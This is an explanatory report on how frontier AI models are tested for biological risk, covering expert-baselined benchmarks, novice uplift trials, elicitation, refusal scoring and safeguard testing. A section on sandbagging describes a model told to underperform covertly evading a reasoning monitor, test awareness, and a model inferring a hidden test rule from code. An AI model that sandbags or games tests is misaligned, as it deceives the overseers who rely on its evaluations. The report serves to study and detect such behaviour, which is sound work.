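| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | 0.90 |

Models were weakest on the third task, for which there is no published method. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that the models can apply established techniques as well as an expert, but are worse at finding new solutions. If so, the results are stronger evidence that models can help people do what specialists already do than that they can help specialists go further. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the third task on every attempt, so the study could not measure how well they could do it. SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a refusal can hide a strong capability, because the version prepared for launch refused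 the task while a variant without safeguards set a new record.

All eight models did better than the median expert on every task they attempted, but on the DNA task a model could do so with a very low score. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 on that task, more than twice the experts' mean, yet this placed it only at the 58th percentile of the twelve experts. Five of them must therefore have scored about 0.75 or higher. Five scores of 0.75 add up to 3.75, and all twelve scores add up to only about 4, so the other seven experts must have scored almost nothing. The mean thus combines five experts who largely solved the problem with seven who made almost no progress, and the median expert was among the seven.

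Liu and colleagues suspect that their study design lowered the experts' scores. They set every task as a programming problem, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand, and several participants lost marks through coding mistakes. Letting participants work in their usual way would make the comparison fairer. It would also bring it closer to the definition of uplift, because an attacker without a model could still use ordinary design software.

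The team checked whether success on the computer carries over to a laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit and photographs of the robot, then passed back any error messages until the program ran. In all three trials the robot assembled the expected DNA, which shows that an AI-written program can control real equipment correctly. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it hadn't always checked its work there. The person helping had a working robot, a reliable kit and a well-defined job, so the experiment doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

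In RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents could choose a suitable specialised biological tool for a given task, and examined in two case studies how agents began to use one. The agents managed these first steps, so they could reduce the expertise needed to use such tools. Producing a useful design requires much more than choosing and starting a tool, and Lee and colleagues call for separate tests of design ability.

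Tests with more steps involve more design decisions that can change the score. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* argues that choices about how to define, run, score and document such a test affect what its results imply about risk, and that evaluators often leave these choices implicit. For example, ABC-Bench required biologists to write code, which probably widened the gap between their scores and the models', but a reader could not tell this from the scores alone.

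### What happens when models pass the experts

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. For a provider assessing biological risk, a test loses much of its value earlier, when models outscore human experts. The provider can then no longer argue that its model lacks a skill because it does worse than people who have it, even if the model still gets half the questions wrong.

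The VCT has reached this point. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 48%, so the test can still show whether the next model is better. But because specialists average 22%, a provider can hardly use a score of 48% to argue that its model is bad at troubleshooting. Two models already have perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task, so that task can no longer rank the best models.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts 18 models available by July 2025 into green, yellow and red zones. A provider may deploy a green model routinely. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the provider of a red model should suspend its development or deployment. In biology, the lab tested whether models could find errors in protocols, and separately how much hazardous knowledge they had and whether they refused to share it.

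No model crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. It didn't claim that they did, because that would have required more detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. High scores typically leave this uncertainty, because the tests can then no longer support a claim that a model is harmless but are not enough to show that it is dangerous. A provider in this position has to find other evidence or act as if the model has the capability.

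Test developers have responded by making their tests harder. LABBench2 removed the answer options, and SecureBio made its pathogen test more relevant to the agents that cause most concern. *K-Bench* describes another approach, which Benchling used in its BenchBench-Protocol benchmark. The questions come from corrections that scientists had made to published protocols, so the errors are ones that occurred in practice.

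Harder tests bring the scores down again, but a lower score is not always more reassuring. Models scored worse on LABBench2, but their ability to help someone with a failed experiment had not changed. A test can also be harder than the task it represents. If someone could carry out an attack with the skills of an average virologist, and average virologists score 22% on a test, then a model that fails a much harder test may still know enough to help. To rely on a low score, the provider has to show that the scenario requires the skill the model lacks.

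Human baselines also become less reliable as questions get harder, because fewer people can answer them and one or two specialists can easily distort the result when only a handful take part. When a model's help goes beyond what the best specialists can do, there may be nobody to compare it with. SecureBio calls this "super-expert" uplift the most challenging case to measure.

### Does a high score mean real-world ability?

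Critics of these tests object that a model can do very well on them and still be of little use to an attacker. They have a good case where the test question already contains the relevant details. A virologist wrote each VCT question and decided which details the test-taker needed. A beginner in a laboratory would first have to notice that something was wrong, then work out which of many details to mention. If they describe the problem badly, the model may give a sensible answer to the wrong question.

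Written tests also split the work into separate problems. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark omits hands-on laboratory work, unclear goals and the repeated attempts over days or weeks that real research involves. A model might solve separate problems correctly but contradict its earlier advice during a project that lasts several days.

However, the scores weaken an earlier version of the objection, that models could repeat textbooks but lacked tacit knowledge. The VCT uses questions chosen to test tacit knowledge and excludes those a search would answer, and models now outscore most specialists on it. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that much tacit knowledge can be put into words.

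The scores have little bearing on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply about unconscious and team skills. A written test can't cover skills that nobody can describe, however difficult its questions are. If those skills are the main barrier, a model could score 100% on the VCT and still barely help an untrained person. SecureBio treats the link between scores and danger as an open problem, and one of its aims for 2026 is to understand how better model performance changes real-world risk. To measure that, researchers have to watch people try to do the work with and without a model.

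## Do models make people more capable in practice?

A human uplift study is an experiment in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without. The Code lists such studies among its examples of evaluation methods. The usual design is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which researchers adopted from medicine.

In a trial based on the failed yeast experiment, a hundred beginners might each have a week to grow a healthy culture. The researchers assign them to two groups at random, so neither group is likely to have much more skill or patience than the other. If volunteers could choose, those who picked the model might also be the better experimenters. Both groups may search the internet, since an attacker without a model still could, but only one group may use a model. The researchers define success before anyone starts. Otherwise they could measure twenty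 things and report the one that favoured the model by chance.

An uplift trial can also find that a model makes no difference or hinders people. For this reason, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "uplift" a misnomer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half were in a biological field, so they were not necessarily new to biology itself.

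For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, which has legitimate research uses but could also help an attacker. The trial involved no dangerous pathogen, and the researchers chose tasks that did not add up to one real procedure. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid, which everyone did first, and measuring RNA.

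Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and try again when something failed. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked the second group from using chatbots, and nobody in either group could message other people for advice. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial came closer to measuring their full capability than a test of the public versions would have.

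All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome as completion of all three core tasks. After it ended, they lowered the threshold for virus production to allow for the small amounts of material they had supplied, but they did this before learning who had been in which group.

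Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Some of the percentages below are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Handling liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
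| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better. Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but completed the sequence slightly less often, because the sequence required DNA assembly, the one task on which that group did worse.

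The models' best result was in growing cells, where 79.7% of people with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions. The difference is significant (P = 0.025) but deserves some caution. People decided whether to keep attending after being randomly assigned to a group, so the two groups of regular attenders may differ in other ways. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests, and four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one false positive.

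### What nine completions can show

People with models were about a fifth less likely to finish than people without them (5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut completions by about three quarters, had no effect, or multiplied completions by about two and a half.

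The interval is this wide because only nine people finished. If three more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result under the study's test. That is 17% of the group, more than two and a half times the rate without models. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few completions had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

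The researchers had expected the work to be much easier. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, or about 14 and 30 completions. The subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% power they had aimed for.

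The trial is still informative about very large effects. If these models had raised completion to the 40% in the plan, about 31 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. This is evidence against the view that a chatbot in 2025 would take most beginners through this kind of work.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allows for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimate that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval for the core sequence also ends at 2.62, but that estimate is for three tasks in a row rather than one typical task. The combined analysis is weaker evidence than a registered outcome because the researchers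 chose the method after the trial.

If the tasks were independent and each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at three in a row would become almost 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence is only 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The gain is probably smaller because the models gave no visible help with DNA assembly, and because the same capable people tend to succeed at several tasks, as in the example with four stages.

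The models seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few extra people starting a task can raise the figures for several steps. A head start matters in a risk scenario where the attacker has longer than eight weeks, but the trial can't show whether the people who got further would eventually have finished.

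### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI got a very different result with models of the same generation. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices got about 5% right without models and over 17% with them.

Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

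On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models, little better than blind guessing, and 27.7% with models, which was higher than the specialists' score. Novices with models also outscored specialists on the human pathogens test (41.3% against 31.0%), but not on the molecular biology test (25.3% against 32.5%). The specialists had worked separately, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison between novices with and without models is more reliable than the comparison with specialists.

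The design was looser than that of the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned conditions only to the 47 participants who could program, and gave them the longer computing tasks. Ten others, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample for the written results.

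Novices did no better with models on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the relevant method, and suspect this removed the need to search for it. If they are right, part of the gain on the other tasks came from models helping novices find the right information rather than use it. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

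They also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. But participants who did not mention an obstacle may not have encountered one, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

### The developers' planning trials

Most earlier studies with human participants tested whether people could find information or write a plan, which is cheaper and safer than testing laboratory work. The early null results that Peppin and colleagues reviewed came from such trials, including RAND's with 45 participants and OpenAI's with 100, half of whom had doctorates in biology.

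Anthropic's later trials had a different outcome. Novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, without carrying anything out, and the results contributed to the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares published studies and gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio alone doesn't show how good the plans were, since a rise from 10% to 25% and one from 35% to 89% both give about 2.5. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports often leave out basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on an intensive plan.

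The same comparison lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and another pilot with ten, in which the results tended to favour the group with AI. Trials this small can't settle whether models help. If three of four people succeed with a model and one of four without, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour almost a quarter of the time.

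### Why the gains shrink in the laboratory

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study both took place in 2025 and gave participants many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences in model quality therefore can't explain much of the gap between their results.

Scoring explains part of the difference between written and laboratory results. In a written task, a participant can submit the model's answer without understanding it. Novices with models gave answers that were about 38 words longer and more often set out as step-by-step lists, and the researchers conclude that these answers often contained text the model had written. The same can happen when the task is to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. The score measures how good a document the person and the model can produce together, but the person may be unable to act on it. In a laboratory,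 the participant has to carry out the advice by hand and gets no credit if the cells die, however good the explanation was.

The ratios also depend on how well people do without a model. In the laboratory, 55.3% of the internet group grew cells, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without a model, so the ratio could have reached almost 20. The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so they could learn from their failures. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be harder, because biologists usually learn it from a mentor.

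Novices needed some help that was hard to give in text. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that some skills are hard to describe, though it also shows that people can learn part of them without a teacher present.

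The models also made mistakes, and novices were poorly equipped to notice them. In DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

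Finally, novices do not get as much help from models as they could. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat novices who had models. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong with a culture. More practised users might have gained more. However, the people who used the models most were not significantly more successful at growing cells. That may mean that extra use brings little benefit, or that people who were struggling asked more questions.

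### Why these trials are hard to run and to use

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run an uplift study or were running one in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them about biology. The median study had 110 participants, which may be enough if half of them complete the task but is far too few at the completion rates in the laboratory trial. Only three of the 16 studies had more than a thousand participants. Larger samples cost more, particularly when participants need laboratory places for weeks.

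Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so they rely on students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be quite different from an attacker's. Participants' skill with AI also complicates these studies. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about them. Another pointed out that studies often confuse how well people use models today with how well they will use them a few years after release. A provider deciding whether to place a model on the market needs to know how well people will use it later, because it may remain in use for years.

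Training participants closes some of that gap. Most experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, favoured training participants, or using people who already knew the tools, when a study is meant to find a model's maximum effect. The standard adds that such a study may need a version of the model without safeguards. The four hours of training in the laboratory trial are little compared with what a determined attacker could teach himself, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

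Keeping the groups apart is also harder than in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, while patients can rarely get the drug on their own. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops and, at the end, letting them admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

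The models available to participants may change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and then to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks. Because the whole group received them at the same time, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of tools rather than of any one model. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

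*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which piloted a test protocol on volunteers, concludes that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of seeking statistical proof. It argues that regulators do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer. Detailed observation did show why DNA assembly went wrong in the larger trial, but on its own it does not give a signatory of the Code a number to put into its risk estimate.

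Perhaps the most serious obstacle is the time that trials take. Unlike a benchmark, a trial needs new participants for every new model, because the previous ones are no longer novices. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. By October 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year.

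The 2025 result is therefore the best public evidence on practical work, but developers have since replaced the models used, and some of the findings are probably more out of date than others. DNA assembly went badly partly because the models gave wrong sequences. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, judging by their results on ABC-Bench. The difficulty of judging by eye whether cells are healthy depends less on the model's knowledge. A provider that cites the 5.2% in defence of a new model would have to show that its model still fails where the older ones did.

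## What makes a test result trustworthy?

A provider may want to use a low score to show that its new model still can't do something an attacker would need. It then has to show that the score reflects the model's abilities and not a flaw in the test. Appendix 3.1 of the Code therefore requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Lighter checks during development don't have to meet this standard. The Code divides rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

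### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

A test has internal validity if its result is as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. The Code's glossary suggests using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and closely examining what the model did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes a flaw found through such reading. In one test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one always would, but a variable name in the test software included "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred the rule from it. A model that knows the rule can score 20% on average by guessing, while OpenAI had set its threshold at 30%. The final model scored 0%, so the leak did not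 inflate its result, but OpenAI is retiring the test.

Contamination is another threat to internal validity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that it can inflate scores, because a model may remember the answers to test questions that were in its training data. To avoid this, OpenAI had scientists write down 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, alter any that came from publications, and write three troubleshooting questions about each. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on these questions, above the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts (36.4%). On an open-answer version of ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, it scored 41.4%, below the experts' 54%. A model that relied mainly on memorised protocols would probably have shown the opposite pattern, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

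A result has external validity if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. In another test that OpenAI is retiring, the model designed DNA sequences to bind certain proteins, but nobody made the DNA, and other AI models predicted how well it would bind. A better score could therefore mean that the model had become better at biology, or that it had learned to imitate the mistakes of the models that graded it. OpenAI's newer tests use unpublished laboratory measurements instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises a similar doubt about a DNA design test whose automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

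A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. In biology, reproducibility conflicts with the need for secrecy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers public tests, private tests of skills with both useful and harmful applications, and private tests of work that corresponds directly to harmful agents. Outsiders can repeat only the public tests, which are probably the least informative about an attack. Publishing the private ones could help attackers, and the questions would soon end up in training data. The EU Code of Practice lets a provider show reproducibility in other ways, for instance by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation methods, or by having an independent party repeat the test.

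### Elicitation and repeated attempts

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, a process called elicitation. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating what the model can do. Testers can give the model more computation for each answer, better tools and better prompts, or train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning).

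The Code requires testers to at least match the abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario. If those actors include good programmers, for example, testers must build the kind of software around the model that such a group could build. If the provider plans to let anyone download the model's parameters, testers should probably also fine-tune the model, since attackers could.

Tests must also match how people will use the model. If the provider plans to sell it as a research assistant with web search, the tested version needs web search too. Tests must also reflect uses that the provider knows about from similar models, unless it can rule them out for its own model. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods on GPT-6 Astra and still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A provider's safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may be able to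 do more than the tests showed.

Repetition is the simplest way to get more out of a model. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. This helps users only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy with a computer program that either runs or crashes, but a beginner with 20 different explanations for why a yeast culture died may be no better off, because they may not know which one is right.

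The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. An average success rate of 5% across many tasks can mean that the model always solves the same one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts don't raise the success rate. Testers should report how often the model solved each task, as well as the average.

A model that fails every attempt at a task may still have a true success rate well above zero. If that rate is *p*, the model fails 20 times out of 20 with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. After 20 straight failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Each agent had ten attempts at each ABC-Bench task, and ten failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 26%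 at the same confidence level. To show that the rate is no higher than 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

### Refusals and helpful-only models

A model can be highly capable at a task it refuses to do, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Whether a model stays below a threshold can therefore depend on how testers count refusals.

OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific built a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on it when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as correct. If the model was asked each question once, it got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or avoided 16. SecureBio's method, which leaves refusals out, would give a third score.

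| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Counted as correct | 54 of 60 | 90% |

OpenAI's threshold is 80%, which is what the experts' most common answers scored. The model scores below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it otherwise. OpenAI uses the most cautious scoring method, but no scoring method can show whether the model knew the answers to the 16 questions it refused. To find out, testers need a helpful-only model.

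Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for much of its biological testing, including expert red teaming and uplift trials, because refusals tended to lower the results. This version came from a copy of the model saved earlier in training, so it may have been slightly less capable than the final model. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, but Anthropic believes this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions.

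Removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. On a test of predicting protein function, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the regular version scored 0.40. On a test of how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version did slightly better (0.45 against 0.42). The differences may be due to chance, or the training that removes refusals may affect other skills. OpenAI tested both versions and used the higher score for the protein test, which seems the safest approach.

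A model can state a refusal and still help with the task. SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 on nine tasks that involved specialised protein design tools. On one task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks because it then offered a "safer" alternative that met part of the original request. SecureBio's correction excludes every run with a refusal, so in such cases it also excludes evidence of what the model can do.

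### Models that recognise a test

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) argues that frontier models already have many of the abilities this requires, such as recognising tests, behaving differently in them and imitating weaker models. A malicious developer could also train a model to fail. The Code requires testers to minimise the risk of such deception as part of elicitation.

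The clearest recent evidence about deliberate underperformance on biology questions comes from an OpenAI experiment. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

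The experiment shows that the model can underperform when told to, not that it does so unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. The model's helpful-only version sometimes underperformed on biology tasks. This is harder to interpret, but caution left over from training would explain it at least as well as a deliberate strategy would.

A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose. The trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These were not biology tests, which may be even easier to recognise because few real users send a chatbot a virology question followed by up to ten statements to mark as true or false.

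One way to look for deliberate underperformance is to read what the model wrote during the tests. Anthropic describes such a check in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. This works only if the tested model leaves signs in its text, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that newer models can avoid doing so.

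Researchers can also compare a model's scores on the same harmless task with and without a label that presents it as a dangerous-capability test. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses this method on a model instructed to underperform covertly in such tests. A biological version could use the question about the failed yeast experiment. If the model solved it normally but failed when a label mentioning weapons was added, a lack of knowledge could not explain the failure. The comparison would miss a model that recognised the question as a test even without the label, because it would fail both times.

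Fine-tuning can also help reveal whether a model is withholding answers it knows. If it is, a little training on correct answers to similar questions may raise its score much faster than it could learn the biology. Testers can also compare snapshots of the model from different points in training and investigate any unexplained drop late in the process. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team practised detection by trying to work out which were underperforming and on which tasks.

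### Testing the safeguards separately

Capability tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how well those safeguards prevent it from helping an attacker. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show why a provider needs both. They are the same model with different safeguards, so one set of capability results can serve for both. But a test of Fable's stricter biology filters doesn't show how well the safeguards work on Mythos, the version that vetted scientists use.

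Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, the depth of safeguard testing depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguards. A provider that accepts its model has a dangerous capability but argues that filters make the risk acceptable has to test those filters thoroughly, including against people who try hard to get past them. It must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has defeated them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

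Repeated attempts matter here too. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100. OpenAI accounts for this in a test with simulated attackers, which the model passes only if it withstands all of a set number of attempts. The test measures the model's own refusals but not the protection of the whole system, which also includes filters in OpenAI's products.

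Filters that block everything would pass a test containing only questions a model should refuse, but they would make the model useless to biologists. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark therefore has 542 questions, including some that a model should answer and some that it should refuse. When SecureBio ran it on GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters to allow capability to be measured, so SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about how accurately the public version would refuse.

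Refusals can also be a poor guide to how dangerous a model's outputs are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark in which models' refusal behaviour poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences they generated. A provider whose model can design proteins may therefore have to examine the designs as well as count the refusals.

### Staff, access, computing power and time

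Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team of machine-learning engineers without a biologist would not be enough. The Code lists these indications of expertise: a doctorate or equivalent research experience, the design of a recognised test for the risk, or three years of relevant work.

The team needs adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal computations. It also needs information such as past results and relevant training data, which can help it check for contamination. The computing budget must allow for long runs and repeats, including the 300 attempts needed to bring the limit down to 1%.

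The provider must also supply enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks for indentation errors in code. An attacker with some programming experience could fix these in a minute, so the score may underestimate how much the model would help.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, but doesn't set this as a fixed minimum. SecureBio had access to the unreleased GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which includes only six weekdays. More time allows more repeats and better elicitation, but if the provider keeps training the model during testing, the results will apply to an older version.

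### Why scores from different laboratories are hard to compare

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the most widely used biological tests, yet GPT-6 Astra has three published scores on it. OpenAI reports 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and got 57.8% with refusals left out. If OpenAI had left them out too, its score would have been about 60% (55.78 ÷ 0.9267), so the treatment of refusals doesn't explain the whole difference. The remaining difference must come from the version of the model, the test settings or chance.

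The test software can change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated its version of the same test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for its assessment of biological risk. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether it or GPT-6 Astra knows more virology.

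Developers also judge the scores against different thresholds. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, while Anthropic uses the experts' average score, 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Readers often can't find out why two scores differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard and found all of them weak on examples of the test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Uplift studies are also hard to compare. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which stages of an attack they cover and how they score plans.

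In 2026, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a working group on these problems. SecureBio provides technical input. The group's members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological tests. They intend to agree on common terms and on the minimum details that every published result should include.

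NTI's plan, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, gives the example of a model whose score changes when testers set its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", a setting that reports don't always mention. The group's shared template would record the system tested, the procedure, the results, their uncertainty and the decision they should inform. The group also wants to keep capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies separate because they support different conclusions. It would accept a low score as evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and testers had made an adequate effort to elicit it.

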